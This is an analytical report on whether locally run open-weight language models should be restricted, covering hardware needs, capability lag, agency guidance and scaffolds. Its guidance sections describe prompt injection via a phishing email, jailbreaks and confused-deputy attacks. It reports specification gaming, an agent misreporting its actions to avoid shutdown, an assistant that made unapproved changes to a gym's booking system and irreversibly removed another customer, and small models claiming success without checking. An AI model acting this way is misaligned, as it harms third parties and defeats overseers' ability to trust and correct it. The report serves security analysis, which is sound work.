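# Security arguments for and against restricting locally run open-weight language models

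## What it means to run an open-weight model locally

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a person needs only these and suitable software to run it. People can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through a service its developer controls. A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware, where its developer cannot monitor it, and this has led to a dispute about how to regulate open-weight models. Some people want stricter testing before anyone publishes weights. Others want to exempt open-weight models from duties that apply to closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey advised by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes both positions and recommends neither.

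The security case for restriction begins with loss of control. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers cannot intervene after publishing a model's weights, so they must take all precautions before release. On the other side, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, because anyone can examine them. Both arguments depend on what a model file is, where it runs and how good the model is.

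### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation, and a model file consists of billions of them and contains very little that a person could read. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but copying the finished model costs about as much as copying any other large file.

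Developers offer different degrees of access to their models. Some keep a model within the company. Others offer it through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other programs send the model requests. Some also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Zhang puts the boundary that matters for security at the next step, where the weights become public.

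Most downloadable models are only open-weight, although many people call them all "open source". A full open-source release also includes the training code and training data, under a licence with few conditions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents such a release, which consists of six models, with 380 saved states from different points in their training, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is only open-weight. Moonshot published the weights under its own licence, and NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, lists the size and collection of the training data as undisclosed.

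The missing training data is a serious loss for researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to run or alter the model. The security debate is therefore mostly about weights, whatever the release is called.

### One prompt, two routes

When a user asks a closed model a question, the text travels over the internet to the provider's data centre, together with the user's account details. The provider can first pass the text through a filter, often a second, smaller model that looks for forbidden requests. The server then splits the text into tokens and runs them through the weights. The provider can also filter the answer before sending it back, and can store the whole exchange.

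If the user has downloaded an open-weight model instead, a program such as llama.cpp loads the model into the machine's memory, splits the same question into the same kind of tokens and runs the same calculation. No data needs to leave the machine, and the model works without a network connection. Hospitals or law firms with confidential records may want this, and Bengio and colleagues count control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights.

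The calculation is the same on both routes. What drops out on the local one is everything the provider did around it. A developer that keeps its weights can:

- log what people ask and look for patterns of misuse
- filter requests and answers, and tighten the filters when someone finds a way past them
- ban a user
- update the model for everyone at once
- withdraw the model altogether

A developer can do none of these things when a model runs on someone else's machine. The model still has any refusals the developer trained into its weights, but users can remove them, as a later section explains. The licence also still applies and lets the developer sue users who breach it, but this is of little use when the developer cannot see what they are doing.

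The same model can be available through an API and as downloadable weights at the same time. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline. In the twelve days before the release, it could have cut off any API customer or withdrawn the model. It can still cut off API customers, but they can now download the model and keep using it.

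A company other than the developer can also download the weights and offer the model as a service, which gives that company the powers listed above over its own customers. An open-weight model, whose weights the public can obtain, is therefore locally run only when it runs on the user's own hardware. Much open-weight use is not local because the model files are so large.

### How much memory a model needs

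To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in fast memory, ideally that of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI calculation. The weights take up most of the room. Their size follows from a short formula, in which a parameter is simply one weight:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs about 4 gigabytes (GB), which an ordinary laptop has. The Chinese company Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 for download at 8 bits per parameter. The model has 744 billion parameters, according to its repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, so it needs about 744 GB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes (1,400 GB).

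Real files are somewhat larger. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026), a study of how fast models run on two Apple computers and a gaming GPU, lists exact file sizes. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives sizes for the same models at two precisions, and Thunder Compute, a company that sells GPU capacity, gives a size for Kimi K3.

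| Model | Parameters | Bits | By the formula | Published size | Source of published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 4 | 6 GB | 7.0 GB | *GGUF-Metadata Prediction* |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 8 | 27 GB | 30.9 GB | *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 4 | 58.5 GB | 63.4 GB | *GGUF-Metadata Prediction* |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 16 | 750 GB | 758 GB | *K2-Horizon* |
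| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 1,560 GB | Thunder Compute |

The excess over the nominal size is largest at low precision, because a "4-bit" file also holds scaling factors and usually keeps some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an average of 0.54 bytes (about 4.3 bits) per parameter for such files.

Besides the weights, memory must hold the running program and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. Epoch AI allows 2 gibibytes (GiB, a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte) for the program and 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation. On a gaming card with 32 GB, that leaves room for a model of about 40 billion parameters. Models that reason at length before answering need a larger cache. Epoch AI allows 15 GiB for 20,000 tokens, which by the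 same arithmetic reduces the largest model that fits to roughly 25 billion parameters.

The design of the largest models can lead people to underestimate how much memory they need. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" with 896 specialised blocks, of which it uses 16 for any one token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need different blocks and all of them have to be available.

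"Local" therefore covers very different situations. The file for Gemma 4 12B ran on a MacBook Pro, on a desktop Mac Studio and on a gaming card with the 4-bit format. The study ran gpt-oss-120b only on the Mac Studio. For Kimi K3, the model's page lists a Dell server with data-centre GPUs as a compatible machine, and Thunder Compute says that a hosted API is the only option for most teams. The arithmetic supports this, though Thunder Compute has hardware to sell. A university, bank, government or well-funded criminal group can run Kimi K3 locally, but a person with a laptop can't, at least at a usable speed.

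### Fewer bits per weight

The 4 GB laptop model depends on quantization, which reduces the precision of the weights. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, enough to distinguish 65,536 values, and quantizing them to 4 bits reduces that to 16 values.

A simple scheme works on small blocks of weights. The software finds the largest weight in the block, say 0.7, and divides it by 7 to get a scaling factor of 0.1, which it stores for the whole block. It then divides each weight by that factor and rounds the result to a whole number from −7 to 7. A weight of 0.34 is stored as 3, and when the model runs, the software multiplies 3 by 0.1 to get 0.3. The rounding errors are small and go in different directions, so they largely cancel out in a sum over thousands of weights.

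*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one large model on eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and Korean. The memory requirement fell from 646 to 370 GB, which is less than half because the developers had rounded only the expert blocks. The average score fell by about 1%, from 78.95 to 78.19. Scores on two mathematics tests fell by about 2.5 points each, while the score on one coding test rose by 1.2 points, which is probably noise.

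Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 and simulated the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to work with coarse weights. Kimi K3's original format is therefore 4-bit. Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can also make a 4-bit version without the developer's help, and hobbyists regularly do. Brookings mentions a 4-bit version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that came from Nvidia.

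### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models, and the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. If they were years behind, few people would worry about them.

The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index that the firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

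A gap calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released. Earlier releases had similar gaps at launch, with Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

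Other measurements give a longer lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months on its own index since January, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* separates 17 tests by whether their questions are public. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public tests and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The most likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models towards well-known tests, and that open-weight developers do more of this than their closed rivals. If so, Raschka's three months is a low estimate of the gap in ordinary use. The gap also varies by skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities.

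All these figures concern the best open-weight models, which need a server. Models that fit on a home machine lag further behind. Epoch AI's latest figures for them date from August 2025 and cover models that run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 at the time. On average, these matched the best closed models after 6.3 months on an earlier Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking by users' preferences. Two months later, Epoch AI estimated the lag for open models of any size at about three months. The methods differ, but comparing the estimates suggests that fitting a model onto a gaming card adds roughly three to nine months to the lag. Epoch AI adds that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, which would make the real lag longer.

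Some newer evidence suggests that the range still holds. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 on the same 30 tasks, most of which involved using software tools. Gemma 4 26B, running on a Mac, matched GPT-5 overall, within a margin set in advance. Google had released Gemma 4 about eight months after GPT-5 appeared. GPT-5 was still better at long plans that required keeping track of constraints, though neither model was reliable at them.

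For security, how capable a local model is may matter more than how far it trails the best model. An eight-month lag is little evidence of whether a model can help someone do serious damage, and the capability that a given machine can run keeps rising. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the largest configuration on sale throughout the period. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47, while the hardware barely changed. The 2026 model fits in memory only with many of its weights rounded to about 2 bits, and Epoch AI warns that such severe rounding tends to reduce quality, so the true gain is perhaps smaller, though still large.

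A proposal to "restrict open-weight models" could target Moonshot when it publishes 1.5 terabytes of weights, a website that hosts the file, a company that sells access to the model, or a person with a 7 GB file on a laptop. It could forbid publishing a model, running it, or only connecting it to tools that let it act. These measures would burden different people and address different dangers, from a model helping with a weapon to an AI agent mishandling an email account. Evaluating any such proposal requires knowing who would have to stop doing what, and which harm that would prevent.

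## How government guidance separates AI agents from models that only generate text

Cyber security agencies give separate advice on AI that acts and AI that only produces content, and they worry more about AI that acts. This may be a reason not to restrict downloaded models that have no tools, depending on how the agencies distinguish the two kinds of AI and whom they are advising.

The central document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released on 1 May 2026. The directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the same text with small differences in wording. The centre last modified it on 10 September, so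 the advice is still current.

### What makes a system an agent

The six agencies define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model, such as a language model, to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The system also contains external tools and data sources, memory and planning workflows. Unlike an ordinary language-model system, it can work towards a goal that nobody has fully specified, act autonomously and make long-term plans. Its designers intend it to run without continuous human intervention, and some agents can create others to handle parts of a task.

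The agencies give "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal. If someone types it into a local model with no tools, the model returns a list of suggestions, and the person has to judge which apply, log in to the server and carry them out. An agent with the same goal starts work when triggered, for example by an alert that the server has stopped responding. It passes the alert, recent logs and its own settings to the model, which picks a next step. The agent then restarts a service through a command line, which it can do only because somebody has given it permission. Its designer also chooses metrics, such as minutes of downtime per month, to check how well it works.

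The agencies list six attributes: inputs, goals, models, permissions, tools and metrics. The text-only model in the example has an input and arguably a goal, but no permissions or tools.

The agencies describe generative AI as creating new content, such as text or images, from patterns in large datasets. People commonly use it to make content "intended for human use or action". Agentic AI builds on generative AI by connecting it to other software. The practical difference is that it can then act without a person stepping in. The same downloaded file can be used either way, which raises the question, discussed in the next section, of whether agency belongs to the model or to the software around it.

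### Weaknesses that agents inherit

Some risks of agents come from the language model itself, so a text-only model has them too. The best known is prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as a single sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell a real instruction from one planted in the material. In the agencies' example, a hidden instruction in a phishing email leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

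If a person pastes the same email into a local model with no tools and asks for a summary, the hidden instruction can still affect the summary, which might leave out the suspicious part of the email or present a false link as genuine. But the model can't download anything, so the attacker also needs the reader to believe the summary and click the link. The section on cyber attacks covers how often such attacks succeed against agents.

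Models also make things up. The agencies attribute this to training, which typically rewards answers that resemble text people rate highly and does not teach the model to recognise when a question is beyond its knowledge. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its trained refusals, also work on text-only models.

Adding tools makes these weaknesses more dangerous. A web search or a database gives attackers another place to plant instructions, and a tool that runs scripts or sends email turns a bad output directly into an action. In a chat window, the user might notice the mistake before acting on it. Mistakes can also build up, because an agent uses the result of one step as the starting point for the next.

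### Five categories of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of AI agents into five categories and give an invented scenario for each. The categories describe agents inside organisations, so readers have to infer which risks remain when a model runs locally without tools.

Privilege risks come from the permissions an agent holds. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act on their behalf. The risk doesn't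 arise for a model without tools, which has no credentials to steal and no rights to abuse. The program that runs the model has the rights of the user's account, but the model's text can't use them unless somebody has tampered with the program.

Design and configuration risks arise from how an organisation sets up the system. In the example scenario, a customer support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that nobody has properly reviewed. The system checks permissions when it starts and then relies on the stored result, so an attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions. Weak separation between systems then lets the attacker move on to billing and refunds. A text-only model makes no such permission decisions. Part of this category still applies to text-only models, because a company can leave its model server open to the internet or install a bad component,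 as it can with any other server software.

Behaviour risks are harder to assign. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the group allowed to delete them. The category also covers specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated goal in a way its user did not intend. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. Deception is also included, such as when an agent misreports its actions to avoid shutdown.

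A text-only model can produce the same bad ideas as an agent, but only as advice. It might recommend switching off updates or give a false account of its own reasoning. A person has to act on the advice, and how much this protects them depends on what they know. An experienced administrator would probably reject the suggestion about updates, but a small business owner with no technical staff might not.

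Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw makes several agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce invented results that others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data. Most of this cannot happen with a single model without tools. The supply chain remains a concern, since the model file and the program that runs it both come from third parties. "Sponge attacks", inputs designed to use up computing power, are also a concern if outsiders can reach the server, but on a private laptop usually only the owner can send the model anything.

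Accountability risks arise when it is hard to find out afterwards why something happened. When several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, each may have handled only a small part of the decision, and the logs may be too scattered to show which part went wrong. A text-only exchange is easier to trace because it has one question, one answer and a person who decided what to do with the answer. The agencies also put factual accuracy in this category, and inaccuracy is just as much a problem for a local model that only generates text.

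Local use can make accountability worse for anyone outside the organisation, because no provider logs the exchange and a person running a model at home may not keep a record either. A fraud investigator would then have less evidence. The agencies don't address this because their advice is for organisations auditing their own systems.

### Low-risk tasks and the gym booking

The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. An agent's designers or operators, not the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval. Resetting a system or deleting critical records should always need approval. The agencies propose classifying other actions by their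 likely impact and whether they can be reversed.

It is unclear how strictly the agencies mean the low-risk rule. In their introduction, they tell organisations to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks, but in their conclusion they advise "beginning with" such tasks, and elsewhere they recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages. They also acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. The rule therefore looks like a starting point until testing methods and standards mature.

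ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a note linking the incident to the guidance's warnings about specification gaming. The note advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do, particularly when other people could be affected.

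Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, but the agent harmed the other customer because it could make changes in the booking system. The subject of a task is therefore not enough to determine whether it is safe to hand over. A text-only model could have told the user when bookings opened and might have explained how to get round the limit, but the user would have had to remove the other customer personally. Given the same access, either an open-weight or a closed model could have caused the incident. This is a single case known from a news report, and it does not show how common such behaviour is.

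### Guidance for AI that is not agentic

Older advice fits a locally run model more closely. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, mainly on their own premises or in a private cloud. It explicitly excludes organisations that use AI run by others. The guidance therefore covers a hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own server, but not one that sends its questions to ChatGPT.

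The guidance covers all systems based on machine learning and has no separate rules for agents. It treats a model as software that may contain vulnerabilities or malicious code. NSA and its partners tell organisations not to run an imported model on their main network straight away. Staff should first inspect it in a separate secure area, scan it for malicious code, and use checksums or digital signatures to confirm that nobody has altered the file. They should then run it in an isolated environment and log its inputs and outputs. If they modify the model or replace it with a new version, they should test it again.

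This advice applies to a model with no tools, so the agencies don't assume that a text-only model is harmless. Most of the measures protect the organisation from a bad file or an outside attacker. They would do little to stop an employee from asking the model for help with a crime, though the logs might reveal the request later.

NSA and its partners also want organisations to guard model weights with encrypted storage and a rule that two people must be present for access, because the weights represent a large investment in computing power and data. Secrecy is pointless for weights that anyone can download, but an organisation still has to make sure nobody has changed its copy. If it has fine-tuned the model on confidential records, the new weights may be worth stealing.

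The document is from April 2024, and parts of it are dated. It lists prompt injection, now a central worry, as one example of malicious input that an organisation should screen out. But the six agencies still included the document in the reading list of their 2026 guidance on agents, so organisations that run a model locally can treat it as current and add the newer guidance if they connect the model to tools.

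The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a more formal separation. It maintains a large catalogue of security and privacy controls called SP 800-53, and it is now preparing "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays:

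- adapting and using generative AI, such as a language-model assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST renamed the project in October. The words "super intelligence" in the title therefore don't refer to a new kind of system.

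NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines generative AI as AI that creates new content in response to users' prompts. It describes agent systems as able to make decisions autonomously and take action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Under this scheme, a company running a local chatbot would use the overlay for generative AI. If the company then connected the chatbot to its email system, it would need the overlay for agents, even though the model's weights had not changed.

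These overlays are still mostly a plan. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft within months. By 20 October 2026 it had posted only an annotated outline, which was for predictive AI. NIST says the overlays will be voluntary.

Other recent American documents make a similar distinction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. Such a system typically consists of at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, states in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that agents can create content and also operate autonomously to complete complex tasks.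 In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI with a separate index for attacks on agentic systems, and is taking comments until 18 December.

### Borderline systems

The definitions agree that a model that answers questions in a chat window and has no other connections is generative, and that software that manages a company's payments overnight is an agent. Many products fall between these clear cases, and the most useful document on them comes from Singapore.

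The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no agreed definition of an agent. It describes agents as commonly having "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps, towards a goal set by the user. IMDA counts memory among the parts of a simple language-model application, so remembering earlier conversations does not by itself make a chatbot an agent. The six agencies, however, include memory in their list of an agent's components.

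IMDA separates two properties that the other definitions tend to combine. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. A text-only model has no action-space, so it can't change anything outside the conversation, even if it is very capable and its user lets it reason for an hour without interruption.

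The table applies the two fullest definitions to some common products.

| System | Action-space | Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance | Under the IMDA framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model with no tools | None | Generative | Not an agent |
| Code completer | None | Generative | Not an agent |
| Chatbot that runs one fixed web search per question | Reading the web | Probably generative | Probably not an agent |
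| Chatbot that plans its own series of searches | Reading the web | Unclear | Agent |
| Model that acts only after a person approves each step | Whatever its tools allow | Unclear | Agent with low autonomy |

Web search is hard to classify because it seems passive. IMDA gives it as an example of an action, so a chatbot that searches, reads the results and decides what to look for next has the main features of an agent. The six agencies discuss web search as a data source through which attackers can insert instructions. They also expect an agent to pursue goals and make long-term plans, and a chatbot looking up a train time does little of either.

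Even a tool that only reads, such as web search, can leak data. Search terms leave the user's computer, and the agencies warn that a compromised agent can use its tools to send data out unnoticed. A web page could contain a hidden instruction to include something from the user's confidential notes in the next search. Someone who runs a model locally for privacy gives up some of that privacy by adding web search.

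A code completer suggests the next few lines of a program, and the programmer decides whether to keep them. This is content for human use, so it counts as generative under either definition. The coding assistants that IMDA lists among today's agents do more. For example, an assistant that edits files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail is planning and acting over several steps. Both products may use the same model. The completer can still do harm if the programmer accepts insecure code without looking, which is another case of text causing damage only through a person.

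The definitions differ most over a model that has tools but waits for approval before every action. The six agencies describe agents as acting "without requiring human intervention", which, read strictly, would exclude such a model. Yet the same agencies recommend mandatory human approval as a way of controlling agents, which suggests that adding an approval step doesn't stop a system from being an agent. IMDA is clearer, because it still calls a system an agent at the most cautious of its four levels of human involvement, "agent proposes, human operates", where a person reviews and approves every action.

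IMDA's answer makes more sense for security. Having a human approve every action is a weaker assurance than giving the model no tools. Approval reduces the agent's autonomy but leaves its action-space unchanged, because its tools and passwords are still connected, and an attacker can try to get a harmful action past the reviewer. People also tend to trust automated systems too readily (automation bias). If a reviewer approves a hundred actions at two seconds each, the agent runs almost as freely as it would without review. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

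### What the guidance leaves open

All of this advice is for organisations that want secure systems. The 2024 guidance helps them protect a model from attackers, and the 2026 guidance helps them keep an agent from doing damage or falling under an attacker's control. The case for restricting open weights rests largely on cases where the person running the model is the attacker. A fraudster who uses a local model to write convincing emails needs no agent and has no interest in official advice on safe deployment. The agencies describe generative content as material for human use or action, which includes harmful use.

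The six agencies conclude that agents bring risks beyond those of traditional software and generative AI. This comparison doesn't show how large the risks of generative AI are, so opponents of restriction can't cite the guidance as official approval of text-only models.

The guidance also offers little support for restriction. None of these documents specifies which models a developer may publish, or how capable a model must be before publishing it is too dangerous. NIST covers misuse in a separate draft for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The deployment advice is also voluntary. According to Conventus Law, a legal news service, so is compliance with Singapore's framework, though organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

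The guidance supports treating the connection to tools as a separate decision. Unauthorised payments, deleted logs and the lost place on the gym's waiting list all required a system with access to tools. An organisation that controls both the model and its connections can prevent such harms by limiting that access, whether the model is open or closed, without anyone having to withdraw the weights. But a private user who has downloaded a model can add tools to it at any time, and neither the developer nor a cyber security agency can refuse permission.

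## Whether agency belongs to the model or to the software around it

Anyone who wants to regulate agents and leave text-only models alone needs an argument like this one:

1. A model without tools cannot act.
2. The gravest security failures require action.
3. A local text-only model therefore poses little security risk.
4. Restricting it is therefore unwarranted.

The argument is attractive because it starts from the true premise that a file of weights does nothing by itself. Whether its conclusion follows depends on how much someone has to add to the file to get an agent, and on who else can carry out the actions.

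### The scaffold loop

The addition can be very short. Developers call the software that turns a model's text into actions a scaffold or a harness. One of the simplest is ReAct, which METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes as taking an action, seeing the result and repeating. Written out as an algorithm, it looks like this:

1. Put the task and a list of permitted actions into a prompt.
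2. Run the model on the prompt and read the action it proposes.
3. Execute that action.
4. Append the result to the prompt and return to step 2, unless the model has declared the task finished or a limit on time or steps has run out.

Suppose a user wants to sort a folder containing invoice.pdf, notes.txt and beach.jpg. Without a scaffold, the user lists the files and asks a local model what to do. The model returns five commands, two to create folders called Documents and Pictures and three to move the files. The user then types them in.

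With a scaffold, the user states the task once. The first prompt gives the model four commands it may use, for listing a folder, creating a folder, moving a file and finishing. The model has no information about the files yet, so it returns the command for listing the folder. The scaffold, an ordinary program running with the user's permissions, recognises the command, runs it and adds the three file names to the prompt. The model then returns a command to create a Documents folder, and the scaffold runs that too. After seven runs of the model (one listing, two new folders, three moves and a finish), the files are sorted. If a Pictures folder already exists, the command to create it fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt, and a reasonably good model will go on to move the photo.

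The model uses the same weights and does the same calculation whether a scaffold program or a person carries out its commands. A person who types in each command and pastes back the output is doing the scaffold's job, only more slowly.

Users don't have to write a scaffold either. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested six open-source programming scaffolds with about 2,000 to 200,000 stars, a rough sign of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The claim that a model without tools cannot act is therefore true of a particular installation only until someone connects it to tools, so it is weak evidence of what the downloaded model could later do.

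### When a person does the acting

Grave security failures require action, since text alone can't empty a bank account or release a pathogen. But a person can take that action by following a model's advice, so the failure doesn't require an AI agent.

The argument uses "act" in two senses. A model without tools cannot act in the sense that the software does nothing outside the conversation. In that sense, the claim about grave failures is false, because people can cause such failures themselves with a model's help. If "act" also covers what people do, the claim is true, but the lack of tools no longer shows that the risk is small. How much a model's advice adds to what people could do anyway is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

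A text-only installation poses little risk of the unauthorised payments and deleted logs described in the official guidance on agents. That doesn't settle whether a developer should be allowed to publish the weights, because publication allows every other use as well. Even a serious risk would not be enough to justify a restriction, which could do more harm than it prevents or fail to stop the people causing the harm.

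### Why a scaffold is not enough

Defenders of the argument have a stronger case if they point to the model's limited skill rather than its lack of tools. A scaffold lets a model act but doesn't make it good at acting. Long tasks need planning and reliable tool use, which depend on training, and the small models most people can run often fail at such tasks.

Part of the reason is that errors compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and can't be repaired, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It would finish a 20-step task 36% of the time at 95% accuracy per step, and 82% of the time at 99%. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, METR attributes models' growing ability to finish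 long tasks mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

*UniToolCall* (2026) used the strictest version of this scoring, in which one wrong tool call fails an entire conversation. Almost every model scored zero over several turns, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant. Special training raised the share of conversations still free of errors by the second turn on a public benchmark from 3.3% to 50%. *ProgAgent* (2026) compared trained models with their untrained versions inside the same scaffold, so any improvement came from the weights. It found gains both from training on examples and from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

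The results of *AgentFloor*, in which Gemma 4 26B matched GPT-5 overall, look different when separated by type of task:

| Type of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 100% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first result | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing what to do next from a result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining sources and recovering from conflicts | 40% | 42% |
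| Long plan under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |

The differences among the middle three rows are too small to mean much, because each row covers only five tasks in several wordings, but the drop from the top row to the bottom row is clear. A model with 3 billion parameters could reliably make single tool calls. The best open-weight model scored 16% on the long plans, which had at most ten steps. All the open-weight models tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't cover the largest ones, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

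*PSE* (2026) separates agent work into planning, choosing a tool and executing the call, and finds that planning depends most on the model's ability. A bad planning decision could send the whole task in the wrong direction even when a stronger model did everything else.

### How much better software can recover

A scaffold can supply some of what a small model lacks. Wang and Huang (2026) built Mingbird, a scaffold for models of one to nine billion parameters, and compared it with three others. They tested each scaffold with four open models on 18 tasks that required usable files. With a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Mingbird scored 0.821 out of 1, while the best of the other scaffolds scored 0.271 with the same weights on the same machine.

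With this smallest model, Mingbird's rivals scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the runs stopped within two minutes although the model had at least ninety minutes. Small models tend to stop before the files exist, repeat one action until time runs out, or report success without checking. Mingbird checks the working folder itself and does not accept a task as finished if the checks fail. In a separate test on 18 new tasks, switching off most of these completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 points. Telling the model in the prompt to make the same checks did not close the gap.

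Wang and Huang tested their own product, Mingbird, against scaffolds designed for large cloud models, so the comparison may favour it. Zhao and colleagues, who had no scaffold of their own in their comparison, still found large differences. They tested three open models with each of six scaffolds on 100 real software bugs. Each model was small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. Qwen3-Coder-Next fixed 63 bugs with OpenHands and 19 with AutoCodeRover. No scaffold was best for every model. SWE-agent was among the worst for Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 22 fixes, but tied for the best for GLM-4.7-Flash, with 51.

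Stronger models may need less help from their scaffolds. METR found that Claude Code and Codex, the specialised scaffolds from Anthropic and OpenAI, did no better than its own default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR tested only those two models, however. Wang and Huang cite a comparison of five models by Starace in which changing the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 percentage points.

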